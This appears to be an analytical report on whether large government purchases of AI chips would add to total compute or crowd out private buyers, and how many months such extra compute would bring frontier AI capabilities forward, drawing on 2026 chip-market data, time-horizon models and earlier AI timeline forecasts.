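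The middle row depends on how companies react to higher prices. If they bought the same amount of compute at any price, they would spend more of their own money and the net addition would be $207 billion. If they cut their purchases by about 2% for every 1% rise in price, it would be $83 billion. With fixed supply, the net addition is zero however companies react.

Chip prices don't always rise when demand does. Nvidia absorbed higher costs in 2026 to honour prices it had already agreed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Customers who can't get chips at a fixed price have to wait. If the government used a priority rating to buy at that price, it would get the full $250 billion worth of chips, companies would get that much less, and suppliers would make no extra profit.

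### Evidence from research funding

Economists have studied crowding out in public research programmes, where the scarce input is usually people. Most research spending goes on salaries, and training a physicist takes many years. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used pay data from the Current Population Survey, a large US household survey. When federal research spending rose, scientists' wages rose significantly, especially in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Part of the public money therefore bought the same work at a higher price.

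Goolsbee calculates that conventional estimates of what research funding achieves may be 30% to 50% too high. If a programme appeared to produce $100 million of extra research, the true figure would be about $67 million to $77 million. Companies without federal money also had to pay the higher wages, which made their own research more expensive. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, an article about the study, points out that journalists and lawyers can't easily become electrical engineers when the pay improves.

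Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, found that when government research funding rose by 10%, companies' own research spending rose by roughly 5%. They compared companies' spending with earlier government funding, using data on industries in OECD countries, a group of mostly rich economies, and on individual firms in France. A simple comparison could mislead, because governments may choose industries that are already growing. The researchers therefore used the changes in public funding that they could predict from defence research budgets, which depend heavily on wars and international tension. Research employment rose too, so higher pay explains only part of the increase in companies' spending.

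The two findings are compatible. Goolsbee measured the price of research workers, while Moretti and colleagues measured how much companies later spent on research. A defence programme can raise engineers' pay and still give companies new projects worth paying for. Comparisons between industries can also miss some crowding out. If an aerospace company hires engineers away from carmakers, private research in aerospace rises, but the carmakers' loss is counted in another industry's figures.

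VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their research, gives three reasons why public research money might attract private money. It can cover fixed costs that would otherwise make a project unprofitable, produce results that help other companies in the industry, and help firms that have trouble borrowing. Buying finished chips does little of this. A purchase of 5 million chips doesn't make the next million cheaper to produce, and the largest private buyers can already borrow. Paying for a chip plant or for research on new memory would be closer to the defence programmes.

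Goolsbee's study is therefore the better guide for an order due within a year or two, because the government would be competing for a specialised input whose supply can't grow quickly. The study applies less well over five years, since companies can build a chip plant in about three years, much faster than a country can train a new generation of physicists. But even then, chip purchases would probably not attract extra private money the way defence research did.

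### How tight the chip market was in 2026

Chips normally become cheaper to rent as they age, but for most of 2026 they became more expensive because customers wanted more compute than suppliers could install. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said on a November earnings call that customers renewing multiyear rentals of H100-generation chips had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026).

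Published rental prices vary a lot. The table combines figures from Silicon Data and Ornn, two companies that track these prices, as reported in udn's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026), Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, finanzen.at's *Sinkende GPU-Spotpreise werfen Fragen zur Bewertung der NVIDIA-Aktie auf* (2026) and NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* (2026). The H200 is an improved H100, and the B200 belongs to the next generation, Blackwell.

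| Chip | Period in 2026 | Hourly rent | Tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | January to August | from just under $2 to nearly $3 | Silicon Data |
| H100 | January to October | up 35% | Ornn |
| H200 | January to October | up 160% | Ornn |
| B200 | January to August | from just under $5 to $5.50–5.80 | Silicon Data |
| B200 | January to October | up 120% | Ornn |
| B200 | 30 May to 21 June | from $6.11 to $4.22 | Ornn |
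| B200 | 8 to 24 November | down 8.8% | Ornn |

The two trackers give roughly similar figures for the H100 but not for the B200. They cover only part of the market because most large customers rent under private contracts. Hourly prices can also swing by a third within weeks. The rise over the year seems real, but its size is very uncertain.

Nvidia expects revenue to grow by 75% in its 2028 fiscal year, which runs roughly through calendar 2027. MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Says AI Demand Still Outstrips Supply Despite Export Controls* reports that the company had earlier indicated growth would be about 100% without supply limits. On those figures, Nvidia could meet nearly 90% of demand. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia demand nearly doubles as supply meets only 70%*, reports a much larger gap, but may have confused the share of demand Nvidia could meet with its growth forecast, which was also 70% at the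 time. In August, Kress, Nvidia's CFO, said that supply would remain the main limit on growth through at least fiscal 2028, according to ifeng's *英伟达CFO：存储采购成本大涨 供应是限制产能主要瓶颈* (2026).

Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers are better evidence of scarcity than its statements, because a seller benefits from describing its product as scarce, whereas Nvidia would lose money on the commitments if demand disappeared. Tom's Hardware reports that these commitments rose from $119 billion in April to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October, mainly because of multiyear contracts for memory. By September, Micron had contracts to sell more than 75% of its next year's output, according to finanzen.at's *Nvidia Is Reserving Memory Years Ahead. Here's What That Means for Micron* (2026). The research firm TrendForce expects memory to stay scarce through 2027, according to The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA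 GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*.

A $250 billion public order would be very large for this market. If half went on chips, that $125 billion would exceed the $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue NVIDIA reported for the quarter to October.

The market for AI servers weakened suddenly in November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes excess supply, and NOWnews gives some of the figures. One executive said that rents on multiyear contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced servers had fallen by 30% to 40% in a few weeks. At an event for trading chip rental contracts, 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that some developers had rented more servers than they needed and were trying to rent them out to others.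 Earlier that month, however, The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* had reported that start-ups were finding it harder to get enough computing capacity.

New US export rules probably explain part of the reversal. Nvidia told Dell, Supermicro and other manufacturers to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, where Chinese companies had been renting chips, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Causing Sheer Chaos* (2026). Some operators then tried to sell their machines or find Western customers, which moves existing chips to new users without changing how many are made. Weaker demand may also have contributed. World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力* (2026) cites figures showing that total spending on AI services had stalled, but also reports that rental indexes had stayed fairly stable.

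At the start of December, a government could therefore probably have bought some servers without displacing other buyers. But there is little sign of enough spare supply for a $250 billion order. Kress told investors on 1 December that Nvidia still needed more supply, according to MarketBeat.

Supply responds a little within a year. Nvidia raised its growth forecast from 70% to 75% between August and November, partly because it expected to secure more manufacturing capacity. The new forecast implies about 3% more revenue, some of which may come from higher prices. For a large order due within a year, a supply elasticity of about 0.25 seems a reasonable guess. In the example, the government's $250 billion would then add $46 billion worth of compute, less than a fifth of what it spent. With four years' notice, an elasticity of 3 might be reasonable, and the net addition would be $182 billion.

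### When public money would add the most

Public money would add the most to total spending after a fall in private investment. If companies cut their spending from $1 trillion to $750 billion while suppliers could still produce $1 trillion worth at the old price, a $250 billion public order would displace no private buyers. It would also give suppliers a reason to keep their expansion plans. Goldman Sachs' European industrials desk was already expecting a gap in data-centre orders at some point in 2027, according to Freedom Bunker.

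Public money is hard to spend well in a slump, though. If a legislature starts work on an appropriation only once a slump begins, the money may arrive after private demand has recovered. The government might also build machines that nobody needs. Chinese officials encouraged hundreds of data-centre projects in 2023 and 2024, and use was often below 20%, although centres needed at least 70% to break even, according to TechRadar's *Too many GPUs, not enough demand*. Some of those centres may well have added to private spending, but their idle chips did not add to AI training.

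Public money could also add a lot if it paid early for chip plants, memory plants and power stations, because these increase what suppliers can produce. Private buyers already do some of this. Nvidia has agreements worth nearly $3 billion with the packaging company Amkor, and another supplier, Kinsus, plans to expand the capacity it reserves for Nvidia's circuit-board materials to more than 3.5 times the present level, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026). A government that paid for the same expansion would mostly save Nvidia money.

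Private commitments are much smaller for later years. Of Nvidia's $390 billion, $203 billion falls in fiscal 2028, $92 billion in fiscal 2029 and only $26 billion after that. Companies always commit less to distant years, so the drop doesn't mean they expect demand to collapse. But a memory maker deciding in 2027 whether to build a plant for 2030 has few guaranteed sales, so a public purchase commitment could help. Public money could also help with power. Kress said that sites and electricity for 2027 were largely in line with Nvidia's plans, as was part of what it needed for 2028, but that more work remained.

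Some projects are too risky or too unprofitable for companies to fund at any time. A state worried about a war over Taiwan might pay for a domestic chip-packaging plant that costs more to run and is worth the extra cost only in an emergency. It might also buy early versions of an untested chip design, as Britain plans to do. Almost all of this spending could add to private spending rather than replace it, but it would do little for frontier training in the next few years unless the emergency came or the new design worked.

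Public money can displace other spending even when the government is the only possible funder of a project. If a government buys Nvidia chips for university researchers whom no company would have supported, the research is additional, but the chips may come out of another customer's order.

### If only the ownership changes

In a tight market, a government order for chips due in 2027 would probably change who owns the chips more than it adds to the supply. That change can still affect timelines, because owners use chips for different purposes.

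In the fixed-supply example, the government gets $200 billion worth of compute and companies lose the same amount. Frontier developers use perhaps 40% of the world's AI chips, and if OpenAI is typical, about half of that goes to research and training. If every user loses compute in proportion to its use, those developers lose $40 billion worth of compute for research and training. A national project that used all its chips for frontier research and training would still produce a net gain of $160 billion. If the government used its chips only to run existing models, as the Pentagon mostly seems to want, frontier research and training would have $40 billion less compute than before, which would slow frontier AI slightly.

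Users probably wouldn't lose in proportion. The New Indian Express notes that large companies can secure supplies through long-term agreements, while smaller cloud providers and start-ups have less bargaining power. If the government outbid other buyers, small firms would lose the most and the leading developers might lose less than $40 billion. A priority rating could have the opposite effect, because the government could most easily get several million chips at once from the biggest private orders. The effect on the leading developers would then depend largely on whether the government let them use the chips it had taken, as it would in the kind of consolidation that Berg and Ho describe.

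## How much sooner more compute would bring new capabilities

The argument's fifth premise, that more compute would bring capabilities forward, is probably true, though the gain would usually be a matter of months. If a developer's compute already quadruples every year, a government that doubles it puts the developer six months ahead of schedule. The gain falls to about three months if the extra compute doesn't also lead to better methods, or if AI keeps progressing as fast as it did in late 2026. A state-run project could lose that much time to slow purchasing, security rules and merging rival teams.

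### The time-shift rule

Suppose a developer's compute grows by a factor of G each year, so that an initial amount C₀ becomes C₀ × G^t after t years. Public money then multiplies the developer's compute by k, once, and growth continues at the old rate. The developer reaches every later level s years early, where s is the time that ordinary growth would have taken to multiply compute by k:

G^s = k, so s = ln k / ln G

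| Increase in compute | Compute grows fourfold a year | 2.5-fold a year | Twofold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% more | 2 months | 3 months | 4 months |
| Twice as much | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
| 4.5 times as much | 13 months | 20 months | 26 months |

The 4.5-fold row represents the four- to fivefold gain that Berg and Ho expect from consolidation. With the fourfold yearly growth they assume, the rule gives 12 to 14 months, which fits their estimate of about a year.

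Extra compute saves more time when private growth is slow, because companies would take longer to reach the same level themselves. The total computing power of chips sold each year has been growing about 2.5-fold annually, and the leading developers' compute can't grow faster than that forever. If private growth stopped, public money would buy a level of compute that nobody would otherwise reach.

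The k in the formula has to count only additional compute. If a $250 billion order in a $1 trillion market is due within a year and adds only $46 billion worth of compute, as in the earlier example, the gain is 12 days. With four years' notice, the order adds $182 billion worth, and the gain is about six weeks. Counting the whole order as additional would overstate the increase in compute as 25% and the gain as two months.

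Those figures assume that the new chips serve the same mix of uses as the old ones. A national project could instead use all its chips for frontier research and training, which account for perhaps a fifth of the world's AI compute. In the fixed-supply example, compute for frontier research and training would rise from $200 billion worth to $360 billion worth, and new capabilities would arrive five months sooner even though the world had no more chips. This estimate is generous because it treats the project and the companies as one effort that shares its results.

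The lead would also shrink if private spending grew faster than public spending. If private spending doubled to $2 trillion while the government still spent $250 billion, the public money would add 12.5% to private spending, and the project would be about one month ahead instead of two.

### Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model

The rule predicts when a developer will reach a given amount of compute. Capabilities also depend on algorithmic progress, which is the development of methods that achieve the same ability with less compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model that connects compute and algorithmic progress.

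They measure capability by time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. Most of the tasks are software, machine-learning or cybersecurity tasks with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that an eight-hour horizon is closer to what a new employee or contractor with little background knowledge of the project could do in eight hours than to what a professional does in a working day.

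The model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and E is the compute used for experiments. A measures how good the methods are, so that doubling A is as useful as doubling C. The second equation gives the speed at which methods improve. λ sets how much additional experiments increase that speed, and β accounts for ideas becoming harder to find as the easy ones run out.

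If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments each keep a fixed share of a developer's R&D compute, so both grow at the same rate as the total. This gives:

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of R&D compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and methods stay the same. From 2019 to 2025, both time horizons and compute grew at roughly constant rates, which in this model implies that γ is constant. If so, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons.

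The time-shift rule follows from the same equation. Multiplying all R&D compute by k eventually raises the logarithm of the time horizon by γ(1 + λ/β) ln k. Ordinary growth raises it by γ(1 + λ/β) ln G each year, so capabilities again arrive ln k / ln G years sooner.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.454 and take a value of 0.95 for λ/β from earlier work on OpenAI. If compute grows fourfold a year, these values imply that time horizons double every 6.8 months, close to METR's earlier measurement of about seven months. They also imply that only about half the benefit of extra compute comes directly from larger training runs, while the rest comes later, from methods discovered through the extra experiments.

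### The test on Llama and Qwen models

To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues needed models built with the same methods but different amounts of compute. They used two families that each come in several sizes, Llama 3.1 from Meta and Qwen 2.5 from the Chinese company Alibaba. They measured the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen models' time horizons from scores on other benchmarks.

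If γ is constant, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope in both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups, across about four orders of magnitude of compute. The largest models fell slightly below the line. Meta had trained all its Llama models on the same amount of text, which was far more than the compute-efficient amount for the smaller ones. Correcting for this raised the share explained to 95%. At the resulting slope, ten times the training compute almost triples the time horizon.

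The test supports the first equation reasonably well but doesn't address the second, in which compute also drives better methods. Half the benefit of extra compute depends on that second effect. Steady past growth doesn't settle whether it exists, because money, staff and data grew alongside compute. OpenAI's staff, for example, grew 1.6-fold a year. When Whitfill and colleagues add researchers to the model, halving compute growth cuts time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

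The projections start from OpenAI's 2025 forecast of its own spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI would then reach a one-month time horizon at a 50% success rate in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old compute trend continued. At an 80% success rate, the slowdown would delay the same milestone by seven years. Harder milestones would be delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown begins.

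The projected delay to a one-week time horizon is also sensitive to the slight levelling-off among the largest models. If returns to training compute fall as models grow, the delay lengthens from two years to seven. Public money that kept compute growing could then save years. But OpenAI has raised its plans since 2025, so the slowdown in compute growth may come later than projected.

### Time horizons have grown faster than compute

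*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November 2026 METR report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. At that rate, time horizons would pass one month of working time, roughly 167 hours, in autumn 2027, which is earlier than either date in Whitfill and colleagues' projection.

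Time horizons that double every 3.6 months grow tenfold a year. Compute has grown more slowly than that, although the two had grown at nearly the same rate in Whitfill and colleagues' data for OpenAI. OpenAI's total computing power quadrupled in 2025. Anthropic spent 4.3 times as much on compute in the first nine months of 2026 as in the same period a year earlier, and even if each dollar bought 50% more, its compute grew only about sixfold. If the earlier relationship had held, fourfold to sixfold growth in compute would have doubled time horizons every five to six months. Either something other than total compute has become much more important, or the measurements exaggerate the acceleration.

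Measurement probably explains part of the recent speedup in time horizons. In January, METR (2026) replaced some of its tasks and re-estimated the trend. For models released since 2024, the doubling time fell from 109 days on the old tasks to 89 on the new ones, though the models' abilities hadn't changed. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. But time horizons doubled every 196 days over 2019 to 2025 as a whole, and a change of tasks is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

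A second explanation is that developers changed how they use compute. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 analysis of the January figures, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large fraction of compute spending. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. A developer that starts by giving it 1% of its compute can increase that amount much faster than its total compute, but only until the share becomes large. Epoch AI found that three measures of AI ability had accelerated, mainly in programming and mathematics, which fits this explanation well because a program can easily check answers in those fields. METR's November figures don't yet show a clear slowdown.

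AI is also speeding up AI research. METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR believed that much of the increase came from AI's help. The estimate ranges from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, and Anthropic removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public version.

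This weakens Whitfill and colleagues' model, which deliberately excludes a "software-only singularity". In that scenario, AI systems doing research improve AI so quickly that progress accelerates sharply without more chips. Compute would still matter, because these systems run on chips too. A project with twice the compute could run more of them as well as more experiments.

Some people doubt that the benchmark trend reflects useful work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that AI's ability to do real research tasks inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict, at least for tasks it could complete 80% of the time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) does describe much lower ability than METR's 27 hours. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35%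 of those that would take four to eight.

It is less clear from OpenAI's figures that ability is growing slowly. In March, agents had completed only 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they did better than that on tasks twice as long. A rough extrapolation suggests that the length of task they could complete 23% of the time about quadrupled in seven months, which is close to METR's pace. Naam's objection seems right about how capable agents are in real work, but it has only weak support on how fast that ability is growing.

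### Better methods and larger training runs

Jared Kaplan's account of Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) is stronger evidence that compute matters less than the rule implies. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. The final training runs for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than a quarter of the compute that xAI is estimated to have used for Grok 3 in early 2025.

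Models can also improve without a larger pretraining run. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index and o1 scored 142.5, according to IT之家. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, while their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. The gains came from later training, which used compute of its own.

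The usual reply is that better methods also come from compute, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Kaplan largely agrees, calling compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic's spending also supports this reply. In the first half of 2026, it spent enough on training, research and internal use to pay for more than 30 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, so final runs below that size can have taken only a small part of the money.

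OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. If those losses are equally painful, compute accounts for about 0.6 of research output and people for about 0.4. Whitfill and colleagues use 0.33 for compute and 0.67 for people when they add researchers to their model. Survey answers are weak evidence, but these suggest that researchers find a shortage of chips at least as limiting as a shortage of colleagues.

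The next table shows how much the answer depends on these disagreements. It uses Whitfill and colleagues' estimates and assumes that compute grows fourfold a year.

| Assumption | 25% more compute | Twice as much | 4.5 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute drives both training and better methods | 2 months | 6 months | 13 months |
| Better methods also need researchers, whose number doesn't change | 1.7 months | 5 months | 11 months |
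| Extra compute only makes training runs larger | 1 month | 3 months | 7 months |
| Compute drives both, but AI progresses at METR's late-2026 pace | 1 month | 3 months | 7 months |

The last row is lower because a faster trend reaches the same level of ability sooner without the extra compute. In this model, doubling all R&D compute makes the time horizon about 85% longer, and by late 2026 the ordinary trend produced the same increase in only about three months. If progress stayed that fast and the extra compute only made training runs larger, a doubling would save about seven weeks.

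The second row is the most plausible if progress returns to its older pace, and the fourth if it doesn't. Both estimates could be too low if AI comes to do most of the research, because the number of researchers would then depend on the number of chips, and each improvement would speed up the next.

### What a delayed training run shows

Anthropic decided to postpone its next large pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, used its own model to estimate the effect. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the pause would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, an estimate the group thinks is slightly too low.

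The result provides little evidence about the value of compute, because Anthropic isn't giving any up. It is continuing its smaller-scale research and can use the chips reserved for the large run for other work in the meantime. If Anthropic switched off all its chips for six weeks, the delay would be much longer. The estimate does suggest that the date of any single large run matters little as long as other research continues.

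The same model gives much longer delays for a rule that would stop companies from using a new AI model in their own research for some time after training it. Lifland estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's latest model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, at about four months for a 60-day wait and 37 days for a 14-day wait. These results depend heavily on the model's assumption that AI is already doing a large share of the research.

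A national project that put most of its compute into one giant training run might therefore gain less than the time-shift rule suggests. It would do better to give its researchers more chips for experiments and the best available models to help them. Experiments would also be easier to start early, since they don't need millions of chips in one place.

### How state involvement could slow progress

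The benefit of public money would shrink quickly if procurement were slow. Suppose a government orders as much compute as the leading developer has today. If it arrives immediately, it doubles the developer's compute and brings new capabilities six months sooner. If it arrives a year late, the developer's own compute will have quadrupled, so the order adds only 25% and saves two months. The Pentagon was slow to use its earlier reconciliation money, so a delay of this length is quite plausible.

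Security rules would also cause delays. US security clearances normally require citizenship, and many researchers at American AI companies are foreign citizens. A classified project would have to leave them out, wait for exceptions or keep part of its work unclassified. Researchers on isolated networks also find it harder to use outside software and share results.

Anthropic has already accepted some of these delays voluntarily. It moved sensitive training to isolated clusters, fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and began replacing outside software with its own, according to UA.News. Dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 other employees were following them. A government would probably require at least as much. Not all of this work counts as lost time, because some of it may prevent a theft or an accident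 that would have caused a longer interruption.

Consolidation would also require merging rival teams. Researchers from different companies would have to agree on a single plan, and some would leave if they lost their shares, pay or freedom to choose projects. Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023 and announced its first Gemini models that December, so a merger doesn't have to stop work for long. But both laboratories already belonged to the same company. If merging OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind delayed work by six months, the delay would cancel nearly half of the 13-month gain from consolidation, or almost all of the seven-month gain at METR's late-2026 pace.

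Pooling would save some work too, because companies currently repeat one another's experiments without knowing it. But pooling might also lead the project to drop an unpopular approach that a separate company would have pursued. Competing companies can each back a different method, as OpenAI did with the large investment in reinforcement learning that produced o1 and o3.

A government might also decide to go slowly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a law that would let the US government block a training run, or a company's internal use of a model, if either posed an unacceptable risk to the public. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) argues for limiting the compute that companies use to improve AI, by law or by voluntary agreement. It suggests defining this work broadly so that companies can't avoid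 the limit by calling it something else.

The time-shift rule also gives the delay that such limits would cause. A cap that halved a developer's research compute, and let it grow fourfold a year afterwards, would delay the developer by six months. A cap that reduced yearly growth from fourfold to twofold would cause a much longer delay over time, because each year would bring only six months' worth of growth at the old rate. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses similar reasoning to argue that American companies could give up a large share of their compute and lose less ground to China than people expect.

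Slowing or pausing AI development would be easier in a consolidated project than in the industry as it was in late 2026. A company that pauses has to worry that its competitors will continue, whereas a government that controlled all the leading American laboratories could stop them together, though it would still have to consider China. A government that consolidated the industry to win a race might therefore also become able to slow development, and might do so if its own researchers reported that a system was dangerous.

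## The spending assumption in AI timeline forecasts

Most AI timeline forecasts would hardly change if a government agreed to pay much more for a single training run. In the best-known one, which Ajeya Cotra published in 2020, raising the spending ceiling from 1% to 3% of GDP has no effect before 2042 and brings later milestones forward by two years at most. How fast spending grows matters much more. Newer forecasts mostly replace the ceiling with limits on how fast factories can make chips, and public money can only partly change those limits.

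A state could affect a forecast by raising maximum spending on a training run above what any company could afford, making spending grow faster, or keeping it growing after companies slow down.

### Carey's ceilings for companies and governments

In 2018 Carey asked how long the largest AI experiments could keep growing before nobody could pay for them. OpenAI had found that their compute was doubling every 3.5 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The price of computing was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey started from a cost of about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which gives:

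years until the ceiling = log₁₀(ceiling ÷ $10 million) × 1.1 to 1.4

| Who pays | Ceiling for one experiment | Basis | Years until the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company | $20 billion | Yearly research budgets of Amazon and Google | 3.5 to 4.5 |
| The US government | $200 billion | 1% of GDP | 5 to 6 |

The government could spend ten times as much as a company, but at that growth rate the extra money would sustain the trend for only another 1.1 to 1.4 years. That falls to eight to ten months if the government's ceiling is 0.4% of GDP, the Manhattan Project's peak. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had told a House committee that the trend would continue for another five years. Carey thought that companies would have dropped out by then and that a government could continue for at most one more year.

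The extra year would matter only for a milestone between the two ceilings. One of Carey's milestones was the compute needed to simulate a human brain in detail for 18 years, as a rough guide to what human-level learning might take. The median estimate is about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The trend would have reached that by the end of 2021, before companies hit their spending ceiling, so a government's larger budget would not have changed the date.

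The trend slowed long before anyone reached either ceiling, which Carey had allowed for by describing the figures as upper limits. Grok 3 used slightly less compute than the brain simulation would need. At the 2025 price of $140 million per 10²⁶ FLOP, it would have cost about $560 million to train. If Carey's trend had continued, companies would have been spending $20 billion on one experiment by early 2023.

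### Cotra's path to 1% of GDP

Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, wanted to forecast transformative AI, which she defined as AI with at least as much effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Her report first estimates the compute needed to train such a system with 2020 methods, using several comparisons with the human brain and its evolution. It then estimates when someone could afford that much compute. That date depends on better methods, cheaper computing and willingness to spend, according to Epoch AI's summary of the report. Forecasters multiply the three to get effective compute, which is the amount of compute adjusted for the quality of the methods.

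Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, in 2020 dollars. That was consistent with the growth OpenAI had reported and with what a company like Google could afford. She worked out the later growth by asking what a company might pay in 2040 if it expected to build a transformative system:

1. The largest technology companies held $50 billion to $100 billion in cash and were worth close to $1 trillion each. They could perhaps borrow up to half their market value, so one of them could spend hundreds of billions on a single project.
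2. A whole project costs 2 to 10 times as much as the compute for its final run, which leaves about $100 billion for the run.
3. Going from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years means doubling about every 2.3 years.

Cotra rounded the resulting doubling time to two years. It lengthens later as spending nears its ceiling. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* uses 2.5 years for the whole period from 2025, and Cotra confirmed that this figure was reasonable.

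Cotra capped spending on compute at 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, based on the Manhattan Project and Apollo. She reasoned that this spending can't outgrow the economy forever, so once it reaches the cap in the forecast, it grows with GDP, at 3% a year.

Those precedents support a much lower ceiling. Spending on each project peaked at about 0.4% of GDP for all costs, including land, buildings and staff, whereas Cotra's 1% covers only the compute for one training run. By her ratio, a run of that size would belong to a project costing 2% to 10% of GDP. By the same ratio, a project costing 0.4% of GDP could spend only 0.04% to 0.2% of GDP on its final run.

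One reader of the draft thought the ceiling was too low for a different reason. The reader argued that a share of world output would be more suitable, because multinational companies depend more on the world economy than on any one country's. That would raise the ceiling about fourfold. Cotra replied that she had considered world output but would then have wanted a smaller percentage, because coordination is weaker across the world than within a country. She kept national GDP because it offered more precedents.

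As an alternative to precedents, Cotra suggested estimating how much value a transformative model would create and how much of it the developer could keep, then calculating what a rational company would invest. The reader thought companies might spend more than that out of curiosity or altruism. Cotra thought they would more likely spend less, because they might not be able to raise the money. Her method seems better suited to companies than the comparison with Apollo, which had no revenue. The precedents are more useful for states, because a government that fears a rival might spend more than any commercial calculation would justify.

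### The superforecasters' much lower spending

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on catastrophic risks with 169 participants. Eighty of them were superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. Some of the questions closely matched the inputs to Cotra's model, and 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of them. Hadshar compares their median answers with Cotra's figures:

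| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for better methods to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

With the superforecasters' inputs, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090. The chance that someone could afford the necessary compute by 2050 fell from 46% to 20%. The doubling time of spending caused more of the difference than any other input. The most optimistic inputs gave a median of about 2065, and the most pessimistic gave one after 2100.

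The 2090 date isn't the superforecasters' own prediction. They gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance by 2070, while Cotra's model gave 35% when run with their inputs. Most of them therefore probably rejected other parts of the model. Their question about methods covered only image recognition.

Forecasters with low estimates mostly applied a modest multiplier to the current cost of training, which they put at about $10 million. They also argued that large companies were cutting costs and that language models would run short of data. Forecasters with high estimates looked at company budgets and past megaprojects and assumed that AI spending would quickly rise towards those levels. Some mentioned that a country or group of countries might start its own megaproject. The superforecasters' median implies that the largest run in 2050 would cost about $300 million, so it makes little allowance for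 such a project.

### How the old assumptions compare with 2026

In early 2025, Grok 3's training cost probably passed the superforecasters' figure for 2050, even after adjusting for inflation. It was a little over half of the $1 billion that Cotra had assumed for 2025, though an undisclosed run may have cost more. Cotra became less confident in the $1 billion figure in 2022, after technology shares fell, but her original estimate was much closer than the superforecasters'.

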